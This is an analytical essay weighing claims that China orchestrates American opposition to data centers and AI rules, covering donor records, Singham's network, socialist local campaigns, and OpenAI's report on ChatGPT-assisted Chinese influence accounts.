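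Ideas also travel from the West to China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, gave its readers a faithful and admiring summary of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and the essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. But when Amodei called for limits on AI development in September, *'Hidden agenda'* (Kresak, 2026) reported that China read the warning as a "cold war" attack. That reaction would be strange if calls for restraint had originated in China.

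Some American groups do use language similar to Xue's. He called the AI race an "inaccurate narrative", and in July Food & Water Watch called it a "myth" in *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026). But the group is concerned that talk of a race gives technology companies free rein to pollute and widen inequality, and it had asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025, months before Xue spoke. Since Xue and the group can reject the idea of a race for different reasons, their similar language is poor evidence that one learned it from the other.

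### Preemption without the China argument

The policy Muse recommends predates his argument for it. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI in November 2025 and signed an executive order seeking one a month later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argued that a patchwork of state laws would impose large costs without protecting consumers. The magazine added that startups, unlike big companies, can't afford lawyers to deal with 50 sets of rules. This economic case doesn't depend on China having had anything to do with the state laws.

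People who want to beat China also disagree about preemption. Muse cites the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as an authority on technological competition with Beijing. But Heritage's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Congress should pass federal standards first and then preempt state laws, because overriding them earlier would erode public trust and slow the spread of AI through the economy.

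Muse's remedy also doesn't match the harm he describes. A subtitle on the repost accuses nonprofits of "strangling" both data centers and AI. State AI laws mostly govern how companies develop, sell or use AI systems, while zoning boards, utility commissions and permit offices decide whether a data center gets built. Even if Congress overrode every state AI law, a county could still reject a data center unless Congress also took over land use and permits.

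### The Manhattan Project test

Muse says he will pose "a single yes-or-no question" to separate honest AI safety advocacy from "de facto strategic alignment with Beijing". He calls it the Manhattan Project test, after the American program that built the atomic bomb. The reposted passage ends before he asks the question.

He returned to the comparison on May 14, writing as amuse, in *The Anti-Data Center Hysteria Is a Foreign-Funded Repeat*. He asks readers to imagine that in 1942 a coalition of civic organizations demands a pause for environmental review, neighbors complain about noise and lights, and a poll finds that 71 percent of Americans don't want a uranium facility in their community. In this scenario, the country slows down and "the war ends differently". Muse doesn't call the scenario the test, but it shows the purpose of his comparison.

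The comparison leaves out a lot. The Manhattan Project was a secret military program during a declared war, and its neighbors could not object because they didn't know what it was. Private companies build data centers in peacetime, largely to sell services, and ask local governments for permission and often for tax breaks. A yes-or-no question would also misrepresent people who wanted the United States to have the bomb but wanted limits on it. The physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the country to start atomic research in 1939, and in 1945 he petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

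No single question could do what Muse asks. A person can be both "honest" and "aligned with Beijing", since someone sincere can support a policy that happens to help China. An honest opponent of data centers would therefore fail the test by answering truthfully. A question about policy also can't reveal whether anyone gives the person orders, and someone secretly working for Beijing could lie.

Such a test would also mostly flag people who take no direction from China. Suppose that 10 out of every 10,000 opponents of data centers secretly take direction from China, that all ten fail the test, and that 30 percent of the other 9,990 fail it because they sincerely hold the suspicious opinion. The test would flag 3,007 people, and only about one in 300 of them would be taking direction. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever secret agents are rare and the suspicious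 opinion is common. Opposition to data centers is very common. In a May Gallup poll that Muse cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

A yes-or-no question such as "Should the United States slow down even if China doesn't?" could still distinguish between policies. Sanders's bill would slow the United States down even if China didn't, while Krueger, who appeared alongside him, proposed that all countries stop together. That difference matters a great deal for the balance of power, but it is not evidence about either man's loyalty.

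Preemption would make a particularly bad test because people with the same fear of advanced AI disagree about it. In June two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create national rules and override state ones. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far and reported that safety advocates were divided over whether it was good enough.

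### The two fronts in the April essay

Muse had made a fuller case on April 24, five days before the panel, in the Amuse on X essay about China's "two-front war". He argues that China steals American AI and obstructs the data centers that would keep America ahead.

Muse's evidence of theft is specific and mostly concerns distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers so that it learns to imitate them cheaply. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to collect outputs from its models. Muse also cites the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage.

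He has nothing similar for the other front, data centers. He admits that the record there is "less definitive" and that nothing in it "proves a chain of command", yet he opens the essay by saying that the public record supports the conclusion that China is doing both. Because he presents the two as fronts in a single war, the evidence of theft makes the claim about data centers look better supported than it is.

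Instead of direct evidence, he offers a "convergence" of three things. China would gain from a slower American buildout, the FBI and other agencies have documented Chinese influence methods, and a well-organized American movement opposes data centers. Each of these is broadly right. A June study from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, but called the lead "fragile" and listed political opposition among the tightening constraints. The movement is also organized. The June essay quotes a Food & Water Watch employee who told Wired that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea". It has not won everywhere, though. Muse wrote in April that Maine had passed what could become the first statewide moratorium, but by June Fortune (2026) listed it among the failures.

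All three would be true whether or not China had any part in the movement. China would gain from American delays, for example, even if nobody in Beijing had heard of Food & Water Watch. Because this evidence is about equally likely either way, it does little to show whether China was involved.

Muse accepts that most activists are sincere, but says that their two main complaints, about water and electricity bills, are "demonstrably false in ways that benefit China". If ordinary people keep repeating the same falsehoods, it makes sense to ask where they got them, but this part of the argument depends on the complaints being false.

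### Water

In April Muse wrote that even a large data center uses about as much water in a year as one midsize golf course. His figures in the May essay, three weeks later, contradict this. He cites a World Resources Institute estimate that a large data center with conventional evaporative cooling can use up to 5 million gallons a day, and says that a golf course in the South uses around 500,000 gallons a day in the growing season. By those figures, a large data center can use as much water as ten golf courses, and the gap is wider over a full year because golf courses need less water in winter.

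Muse replies that 5 million gallons overstates what modern facilities need. Evaporative cooling carries heat away by letting water evaporate, so the site has to keep replacing it. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid, and Muse says such a site may need only about as much water as an office building. That is a good answer to the claim that every data center drains the local supply, but it doesn't help a town that has little water to spare or whose proposed data center would use evaporative cooling. Residents need to know the cooling design and the local supply to judge whether the complaint is right, and they can't learn either from a national average for golf courses.

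### Electricity prices

Data centers can lower bills, as Muse argues, because much of the cost of a power grid is fixed and more customers can share it. For example, a utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs that sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year would have to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and the grid can already handle the load, that charge falls to about 8.3 cents.

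But if the utility has to build new lines and plants that cost $50 million a year, and spreads the bill evenly over all its sales, the charge rises to 12.5 cents and households pay more for equipment they didn't need. In this example, households save money only if the new equipment costs less than $20 million a year or the data center pays for most of it. So whether the complaint is true in each place depends on spare capacity and how regulators divide the cost.

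Muse himself describes the bad outcome in the May essay, writing that utilities are building transmission lines to serve data centers in West Texas and recovering the cost from households across the state. He blames the utilities, because many data center companies offered to generate their own power and regulators refused or delayed them. He may be right about the blame, but the households still pay. The refusals also weaken his April assurance that leading companies would rely on power that "never touches the residential grid".

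In April, his evidence on prices was that household rates in Virginia, Texas and Arizona counties with many data centers had kept pace with their state averages or stayed below them. This comparison could easily miss an effect of data centers on rates. Utilities usually charge the same rates across a wide territory, so if customers all over Texas pay for the new lines, bills go up in counties with and without data centers alike.

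He also mentions a pledge that AI companies signed at the White House in March to pay for the new power generation their facilities need. If they keep it, households will be better protected. But the pledge, as he describes it, covers power plants, and his Texas example is about transmission lines.

None of this proves that data centers caused most of the recent increases in electricity bills, and some people surely blame them wrongly. One of Muse's own readers complained under the April essay that their rate had gone from 12 to 14 cents because of an Amazon project that had not yet broken ground. Amazon may have had little to do with the increase, but people can draw such a conclusion from a bill and a local news story without any foreign influence.

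Even commentators who blame China take the complaints seriously. The Washington Examiner's *Don't let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering* (2026) calls local concerns about water and electricity legitimate, and its Texan author shares many of them. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, writes of the opposition in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*: "China didn't manufacture that opposition. It is leveraging it." OpenAI did catch covert accounts, likely from China, that blamed data centers for higher bills, but propagandists have good reason to use true complaints when they can.

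### From shared interests to counterintelligence

Muse's April proposals are fairly mild, though his willingness to act without certainty of Chinese direction sounds drastic. He wants conservative officials to treat decisions about data center sites as matters of national security, companies to explain their water and power use better, and Congress to make nonprofits disclose their donors. Those disclosures could produce the evidence of Chinese direction that he lacks.

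A counterintelligence investigation is meant to find people who work for a foreign power. Most of the people involved have only a view about data centers in common with Beijing, so investigators who start with convergence have to start with opinions. Payments, contacts with officials and fake accounts are much better places to start. Researchers who look for such things had found little by June. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said "We haven't found much" in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). He couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but saw no need for it to. In August, Masley reviewed the newer reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026) and still judged the evidence "pretty weak".

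Muse became more confident anyway. In April he said the record was incomplete. By May 14 he wrote that Chinese funding was "no longer a matter of speculation" and that some of the people funding the opposition were America's enemies. In June he returned to "motive plus mechanism" but said the burden of proof belonged to anyone who thought it was all a coincidence. The person making such a serious accusation should carry that burden, because a county activist can't prove that no Chinese money has ever reached a group several steps removed from them.

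### The same reasoning applied to preemption

The convergence argument can also be used against federal preemption of state AI laws, the policy Muse wants most. American states now actively oppose Chinese influence. Michael Lucci, whose group State Armor works with governors, attorneys general and legislators, told Congress that it aims to "leverage state powers against malicious influence operations". Beijing might therefore welcome a federal law that limited what states can do about AI, especially if it also blocked their rules on Chinese AI products. Muse himself notes that American counterintelligence officials have warned of Chinese operations aimed at state and local leaders, so China evidently cares what states do. A powerful domestic movement led by the president already wants preemption.

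That gives the same three elements: a Chinese interest, a known Chinese method and an American campaign for the outcome China would want. By Muse's reasoning, counterintelligence officers should take an interest in Muse and other supporters of preemption.

He could reasonably reply that Congress could write the law so that states kept their powers against foreign interference, and that a single national standard might strengthen American companies more than it helped China. Supporters also have their own reasons, such as the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. But these arguments concern the policy's effects and its supporters' reasons, and a defender of moratoriums is entitled to make the same kind of argument.

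Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China is a clearer case of an American policy that could help Beijing. It gave China access to chips at least a generation ahead of its own best technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). The size of the benefit is disputed. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether China even wanted the chips, and Nvidia argues that keeping it out of the market only speeds up its Chinese competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, opposed the decision in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. If a policy's benefit to China were enough to justify suspicion, that suspicion would fall on Trump rather than Mowshowitz.

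## Reports on Chinese state media and foreign donors

Muse argued mostly from motive, while other critics looked for evidence in broadcasts, tax filings and grant lists. Many of the figures that politicians later quoted came from these critics' reports. One of the earliest was the Washington Free Beacon's article about Chinese state media. The conservative news site published it just before the April panel.

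### What the state outlets published

The Washington Free Beacon based its case against China on three main items. In October 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN released a video blaming "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in energy prices on the West Coast, in the Mid-Atlantic and in New England. The China Daily article about American electricity bills followed in March 2026, and in April the tabloid Global Times complained about how much energy data centers consume. The Free Beacon found similar material from other governments. Russia's RT had publicized campaigns to ban data centers in four states, and Iran's Fars News Agency had blamed data centers for keeping old coal plants open.

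The Free Beacon treated these items as a campaign that "appears to have made inroads" with Sanders. They show Chinese state outlets telling foreign audiences that American data centers cause harm, but the Free Beacon gave no audience figures. Its evidence about Sanders was that he supported a moratorium proposed by Food & Water Watch and was about to appear with two Chinese academics, neither of which suggests that he got his views from CGTN.

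The coverage was also fairly mild. The CGTN video attributed higher prices partly to "America's older grid and rebuilding cost", which few American utilities would dispute. Global Times wrote that American data centers faced a "difficult birth" because of Washington's "unilateralist policies" and dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. That sounds more like an argument for trading with China than against building data centers.

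The Free Beacon's best point was that China subsidizes up to half the energy costs of its own data centers. Beijing evidently doesn't think data centers are bad in themselves, so its outlets have some other reason to criticize American ones. They may want to slow American AI, but governments with foreign-language media also like to publicize a rival country's problems, and rising electricity bills would be an obvious subject even if Beijing had no plan for American data centers.

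There seems to have been little of this coverage. Masley, a writer who thinks much of the opposition to data centers is misinformed, cites a count by the research company Alethea, which found about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026. That is about four a day across all three countries, and a small fraction of what their state media published about AI. Much of the Chinese material celebrated China's progress and was apparently written for readers in China.

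### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three routes

In the May 18 Bitcoin Policy Institute report that also criticized Xue's and Zeng's media appearances, Sam Lyman made the much larger claim that foreign influence reached the American debate by three routes. The first was Chinese state media, where he relied largely on the same items as the Free Beacon. The second was a group of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The third was money from European billionaires and their foundations.

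Lyman had a professional stake in the subject. Besides advising Bessent, he had been public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. The Dossier, which interviewed him on its podcast, said he had helped Riot build out a one-gigawatt data center in Corsicana, Texas, and had learned there how "astroturfed" opposition works, meaning opposition that an organization stages to look spontaneous. This experience may have helped him notice organized campaigns, but it may also have made him quick to see one where residents just didn't want a data center.

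In his report, Lyman accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid. He worked from published articles, tax filings and grant lists, and writes that "none of this is hidden". In his conclusion, he leaves it to law enforcement, tax officials and intelligence agencies to find out whether the three routes "formally coordinate".

Lyman says he doesn't know whether the Chinese broadcaster, the American socialist and the Swiss environmental donor work together, which undercuts his main claim that they are running a single campaign. They could all dislike American data centers for unrelated reasons. According to Masley, Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Wired that the institute's examples did not resemble documented Chinese influence campaigns.

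### From a Swiss donor to the Sanders bill

Lyman's most specific argument follows money toward the moratorium bill. He calls it "the cleanest single chain in the public record", and it has three links:

1. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation, founded by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, gave $1,255,000 to Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, the charitable arm of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform.
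2. On December 8, 2025, Americans for Financial Reform signed a letter, organized by Food & Water Watch, in which more than 230 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers.
3. On March 25, 2026, 107 days after the letter, Sanders introduced S. 4214.

The grant is real, since the foundation listed it publicly. It shows that a Swiss donor supported the group shortly before it signed the letter, but not what the donor was paying for. A foundation spokeswoman said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* that the foundation "was not involved" in the letter and that its grants to the signatories were "unrelated". A foundation would probably say so in any case. A grant agreement that mentioned data centers would be much better evidence, but Lyman doesn't cite one. By March 2026 Wyss had given Americans for Financial Reform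 $4,382,000, more than three times the 2024 grant, so the grant looks more like continuing support for a group he favored than payment for signing the letter.

Americans for Financial Reform signed the letter, which shows that it wanted a moratorium. But it was one of 231 signatories by Masley's count, so the letter would almost certainly have reached Congress without it.

The timing does connect the letter to the bill, and the connection was public. Politico had reported that Sanders and two House members backed Food & Water Watch's proposal. Lyman argues that such speed "typically distinguishes coordinated advocacy infrastructure from spontaneous grassroots opposition", but he doesn't say how long other bills take to follow such letters. Masley thinks three and a half months is a long time. Sanders had also called for a moratorium in December, the same month as the letter. The groups probably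 coordinated, since one of them wrote the letter and more than 200 others signed it, but American groups normally lobby Congress this way.

Even if every link is as Lyman describes it, the chain shows only that a Swiss donor supported one of many groups that asked for a policy, and that a senator who favored the policy then introduced a bill. Wyss caused the bill only if his money changed the group's position and the group changed what Sanders did. For China to have caused it, Beijing would also have had to influence Wyss, and Lyman presents no evidence that it did.

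### The $2 billion and the $39 million

Lyman's largest figure is more than $2 billion, the amount six foreign-tied charitable sources gave to American advocacy groups. It comes from Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group that tracks foreign donations, and mostly covers periods of about ten years. The Oak Foundation, a Geneva charity founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker, gave more than $750 million of it to more than 150 groups. Wyss's two organizations gave roughly $700 million. Masley points out that the recipients also worked on conservation, health and social justice. Much of the money therefore had nothing to do with data centers, and most of it predates the current building boom.

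The smaller figure, more than $39 million, comes from an April report by the American Energy Institute. Cowboy State Daily (2026) describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates for American energy from fossil fuels. It searched tax filings, annual reports and grant databases for foreign gifts to 12 organizations that oppose data centers. The donations that the Free Beacon listed in May add up to about the same amount:

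| Donor | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation (Switzerland) | 350.org, Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives, New York Communities for Change, Oil Change International | $18.4 million |
| Hansjörg Wyss (Switzerland) | Indivisible Project, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA | $14.0 million |
| KR Foundation (Denmark) | 350.org, Friends of the Earth, Oil Change International | about $3.5 million |
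| Quadrature Climate Foundation (Britain) | 350.org, John Muir Project | about $3.2 million |
| Chris Hohn (Britain) | Extinction Rebellion | $0.2 million |

None of these donors is Chinese. The Washington Free Beacon named Wyss as the chief donor, although by its own figures the Oak Foundation gave more. Its list covers 11 of the letter's signatories, or about 5 percent. The $39 million is about 2 percent of the $2 billion, but Lyman writes that "a significant portion" of the larger sum now goes directly to the organizations driving the campaign against data centers. More money may reach opponents through intermediaries, but he doesn't estimate how much.

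The $39 million is everything these foreign donors gave to the organizations, mostly over a decade or more, including money for work on oil, forests and waste. Someone who gave to Greenpeace in 2017 may have had no opinion about data centers. How much of the $39 million went to opposing data centers is unknown, and Masley suspects that only a small part of the larger sum did.

News coverage often blurred these differences. The Daily Wire reported that the movement against AI data centers had "received" the $39 million, as if the donors had given it for that purpose. Jason Isaac, the American Energy Institute's chief executive, encouraged this reading by telling The Center Square that a "coordinated network" backed by the money was fueling the opposition. The same article included warnings about China from Michael Lucci of State Armor, although, according to Masley, the institute's report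 does not claim that the money came from China. Lucci distinguished enemies such as China and Russia from "wrong-headed European leftists" who consider energy use an evil.

Lyman links the European donors to Beijing through the Oak Foundation, which has funded environmental work connected with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building ports, railways and power stations abroad. Lyman calls this "direct policy and financial ties" to China. Masley traced one example, a single $1 million grant in 2018 to ClimateWorks, an American climate organization, "to support the greening of the Belt and Road Initiative". China was then the largest public funder of coal power in developing countries, so a climate charity had an obvious reason to try to change China's plans. A grant for that purpose is hardly evidence that China influenced the foundation.

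Foreign donations to political groups can be a legitimate concern even when China is not involved. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving to American candidates, but they may fund advocacy groups, some of which do political work without having to name their donors. Wyss, who has lived in Wyoming for decades, gives partly through a fund of this kind. Lyman wants Congress to make policy groups disclose their foreign funding. A law that also required them to state the purpose of each grant would resolve much of the dispute about the $39 million. The American Energy Institute calls that sum "dark money", which is odd because the institute found it in public records.

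A third report, by the energy advocacy group Power the Future, treats the opposition as a domestic political operation. It describes the Sierra Club, the legal organization Earthjustice and similar groups as "the professional infrastructure of the Democratic Party's electoral machine". In a summary printed by the Grant County Beat, Power the Future says the same environmental organizations spent more than $150 million to elect Democrats in 2024. This weakens the theory of Chinese control because it gives the groups a domestic reason to oppose President Trump's plans. Fox News, covering the report, said it was unclear whether donors to three of the groups had intended their money to be used to oppose data centers.

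On the day Lyman's report came out, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the opposition and that people who used to campaign on climate change had switched to electricity bills. His explanation fits the donor records better than the China theory does, because the donors were foreign and many of the groups were climate groups. But climate groups have their own reasons to oppose buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity.

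### What is known about Singham

The evidence of a tie to China is much stronger for Singham than for the European donors. He founded the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sold it in 2017 for $785 million and moved his business operations to Shanghai. He had earlier consulted for the Chinese technology company Huawei. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the American anti-war group CodePink. The People's Forum, a New York nonprofit that he funds, has openly called him "a Marxist comrade" who gave away most of his wealth.

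In August 2023 the New York Times published an investigation, *A Global Web of Chinese Propaganda Leads to a U.S. Tech Mogul*. It found that groups funded by Singham shared staff and office space, republished each other's work, interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing the connection, and took positions close to Beijing's on major international questions. Singham worked from a Shanghai office shared with a Chinese media company. Shortly before the article appeared, he attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad. Masley, who rejects most of Lyman's argument, agrees that the network is aligned with the party.

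The Times was not the only outlet to trace his money. New Lines' *The Big Business of Uyghur Genocide Denial* found that almost $65 million had passed in five years through entities linked to Singham and connected with people who defended or played down China's abuses of its Uyghur minority. A later Fox News review of tax filings counted about $278 million going to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. (Lyman happens to give the same figure for Wyss's donations to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive group, but the two sums are unrelated.)

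Lynch and Jacobs (2026) reported for CBS News, in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, that Singham's organizations supplied up to a quarter of CodePink's budget, and that the group, once highly critical of China's human rights record, softened its position soon after the funding began. The money may have changed the group's views, although Evans's marriage to Singham in 2017 could also explain the change.

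None of this shows that the Chinese government pays Singham or gives him orders. In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Millionaire Neville Singham Slams NYT For Alleging His Connection To Chinese Propaganda*, he denied working for, taking instructions from or receiving money from any part of the Chinese government or the Communist Party. A manager for the People's Support Foundation, one of the largest recipients of his money, likewise said that it had never received foreign funding or direction. FAIR (2023), a left-leaning media watchdog, accused the Times of McCarthyism and of portraying legal activism as shady. FAIR is right that agreeing with Beijing is legal, but that doesn't explain the party workshop or the undisclosed ties between the groups.

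Lyman claims that evidence linking the money to the Chinese government has already been found in India. Police in Delhi alleged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a network around NewsClick, an Indian news site that had received Singham's money. Lyman writes in his conclusion that the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, but he cites a police charge sheet, which sets out what prosecutors hope to prove and is not a court's finding.

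American investigators may be able to establish more. Lynch and Jacobs reported in July that a federal grand jury in New York was investigating Singham. The inquiry began with the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who act for foreign principals in American politics to register. It later expanded to whether he had moved money unlawfully through nonprofits and lied on their tax forms. ADN Cuba reported around the end of June that prosecutors had announced no charges, and in October IANS's *US probes Singham-linked groups; funding in India, Europe protests under scanner* (2026) described the groups as still under congressional scrutiny. A FARA case would come much closer than a tax case to answering the question about Beijing, since prosecutors would have to show that he acted for a foreign principal. A tax conviction would not answer it, because someone can hide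 their own money without taking orders from anyone.

### What the network published about data centers

Lyman says the network has spent nearly five years opposing American AI infrastructure, AI companies and export controls. Most of his older examples concern export controls. In 2021 and 2023 Tricontinental, a think tank funded by Singham, criticized American limits on selling chips to China, and in one newsletter it quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman. Its views on chips closely match Beijing's, but opposing export controls doesn't necessarily mean opposing the construction of American data centers.

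Masley's clearest example about data centers is a January 2026 CodePink article that openly connects opposition to them with sympathy for China. It attacks two Meta projects, in Louisiana and Wyoming, and describes the fight against them as part of resisting a "new Cold War on China". But Masley says local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by mid-2025, before most of the network's writing about data centers appeared. He saw no sign that this writing had many readers or introduced new arguments.

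Lyman also treats publication dates as evidence of coordination. On March 27, 2026, Tricontinental published a paper on how China was overcoming American technology restrictions, and Peoples Dispatch, a news site in the same network, published an article attacking the use of AI in the Iran war. Lyman writes that same-day publication by related outlets is often a sign of a coordinated messaging operation. The Times had shown that the two outlets work together, but these articles were about different subjects, so their shared date is almost no evidence of a campaign against data centers.

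Masley also searched the signatories of the December letter for connections to the network and found two. The Institute for Policy Studies once listed Singham as a donor and more recently had Evans as a trustee. Progressive Democrats of America has CodePink's other co-founder on its advisory board. Masley could only check public records and may have missed some ties, but two loose connections among 231 organizations are poor evidence that Singham was behind the letter.

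### Local campaigns by a socialist party

Lyman's second report, *The Singham Ground Game*, appeared on June 29 and covers local organizing by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that received 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election. Many of the party's leaders also lead Singham's nonprofits. Across 14 states, Lyman documented 21 campaigns against data centers in which the party took part through petitions, door-knocking, protests and speeches at public hearings. He credits the campaigns with helping to win ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and the rejection or withdrawal of four projects.

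In all, he says, these campaigns delayed, blocked or reduced about $23.6 billion in investment. According to the data page that the Bitcoin Policy Institute published with the reports, that figure adds up five projects in which it calls the party a "critical mobilizer". The party's actual role varied a great deal:

| Project | Value | What happened | The party's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS campus, DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | Village found it "not feasible"; QTS withdrew | Supported a residents' group |
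| Brightseat Tech Park, Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | County paused permits, then passed a two-year moratorium | Led the campaign |
| Project Blue, Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | City refused to annex the site; project moved to county land | Worked with a coalition and another socialist group |
| Rezoning in Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | City council refused | Two chapters brought residents to city hall |
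| Google project, Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew | Amplified a residents' group |

The party probably made a real difference in Maryland. A local public radio station reported that the party was leading the fight, and its petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures. The party also organized heavily in Charlotte, North Carolina, where members went door to door. The city council then voted 11 to 0 for a 150-day moratorium.

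Residents' groups led the opposition in DeForest and Franklin Township, and those two projects account for $13 billion, more than half the total. A news investigation into the secrecy agreements behind the DeForest project also hurt its chances. According to Masley, the Tucson project was delayed but is going ahead outside the city.

In other campaigns that Lyman lists, the party was one of many participants. It was one of six partners in the coalition behind a ballot measure that permanently banned data centers in Monterey Park, California. About 86 percent of voters approved the ban, a result that such a small party could hardly have achieved unless many people already agreed with it. In Cleveland, the party declared "WE WON" after the mayor's office denied a permit, but the office had cited a failed zoning review.

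Lyman chose campaigns that the party had joined, so their success rate doesn't show how much the party helped. He would have to compare them with similar disputes it didn't join. Masley says that the party turns up at most large left-wing protests to recruit members. It may therefore have joined many fights that residents were already likely to win. The research firm Data Center Watch found that opposition had blocked or delayed $152 billion in projects in 2025. Even if the party deserved full credit for the $23.6 billion, which covers a slightly longer period, that would be less than a sixth as much.

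As Masley notes, Lyman's second report acknowledges that American opposition to data centers is "real and mostly homegrown". WSAU, a Wisconsin radio station, left out that qualification when it told its audience that the study had uncovered how "foreign governments and companies" were influencing voters and local lawmakers. It also described the party as having "documented ties to China".

Those ties run through Singham, and Masley found no evidence in the report that Singham funds the party itself. The party was founded in 2004, before Singham built his network. The report also relies on James Chambers, a wealthy former ally of Singham's, who says the party controls two of the nonprofits, the People's Forum and BreakThrough News. If Chambers is right, the party may be using Singham's money for its own purposes, and would have had reason to fight data centers without him. Masley first wrote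 as though foreign-aligned money went directly to the party. On August 23, he revised his post to say it went to groups whose leaders overlap with the party's.

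## Covert accounts found by OpenAI and X

Lyman and the other critics worked mainly from public records. Fake accounts are harder to study because their operators hide who they are, and often only the company running a service can see where they log in or what they ask for. On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, for producing material that fake social media accounts then posted. OpenAI's threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026; PRC stands for People's Republic of China), covers both groups, but only one wrote about data centers.

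### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

OpenAI called this group's work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. It did not explain what first drew its attention to the users, but it gave several reasons for placing them in China. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard script of the mainland, and repeatedly asked for answers in both English and Chinese. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

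The group asked ChatGPT to write and polish its work reports, and uploaded a document about how to influence public opinion and set up accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI concluded that its members were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

OpenAI did not name the company or the provinces, or say which details pointed to government clients, so readers have to take much of its account on trust. If OpenAI is right, the operators were contractors for parts of the Chinese state, but it is still unclear who chose the subject. OpenAI doesn't report that any client asked for posts about data centers, and Masley points out that there is no solid evidence that the central government directed the operation. A contractor might have picked a topical issue itself to show its clients that it was busy.

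The posts were short English comments and images blaming data centers and AI for higher electricity bills. Many concerned a recent capacity auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM's auction had ended at the maximum allowed price, $333.44 per megawatt-day. The account operators told ChatGPT to present data centers as the source of the new demand and to say that ordinary households would pay for it. Fake accounts on X then posted the results with links to real news stories about the auctions.

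The group also asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting. According to the New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, one of its cartoons showed a tycoon with a cigar and bags of cash and looked as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. The operators' grasp of the subject was uneven, and one of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess even though the campaign opposed data centers.

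According to OpenAI, they posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds and, when addressing Chinese people living abroad, as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. In the immigrant roles, they wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now living in America, to talk about the country's "dark side". They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

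One of the operators' work reports set out a plan for Facebook. They would give each account a believable daily life, have the accounts respond to one another to make the activity look natural, keep spare accounts in case of bans, and buy advertisements. This plan was far more ambitious than the data center posts that OpenAI found on X. The range of targets suggests that data centers were one of several assignments for this team.

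### The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign

The other group wrote comments and made cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators wanted President Trump in the cartoons and told ChatGPT to leave out Xi Jinping and any imagery of China. They also wrote in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

These users sounded connected to China's police. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks to public opinion from protests, petitions and police incidents. One user called its own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and told ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China. OpenAI judged that the group was probably supporting the Communist Party's interests but could not establish who employed it.

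OpenAI linked this group to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts seems to have used text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI based the link on their behavior. The accounts, nearly all of which had few or no followers, repeatedly promoted the first group's posts, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This behavior makes a connection likely, but it is weaker evidence than the prompts.

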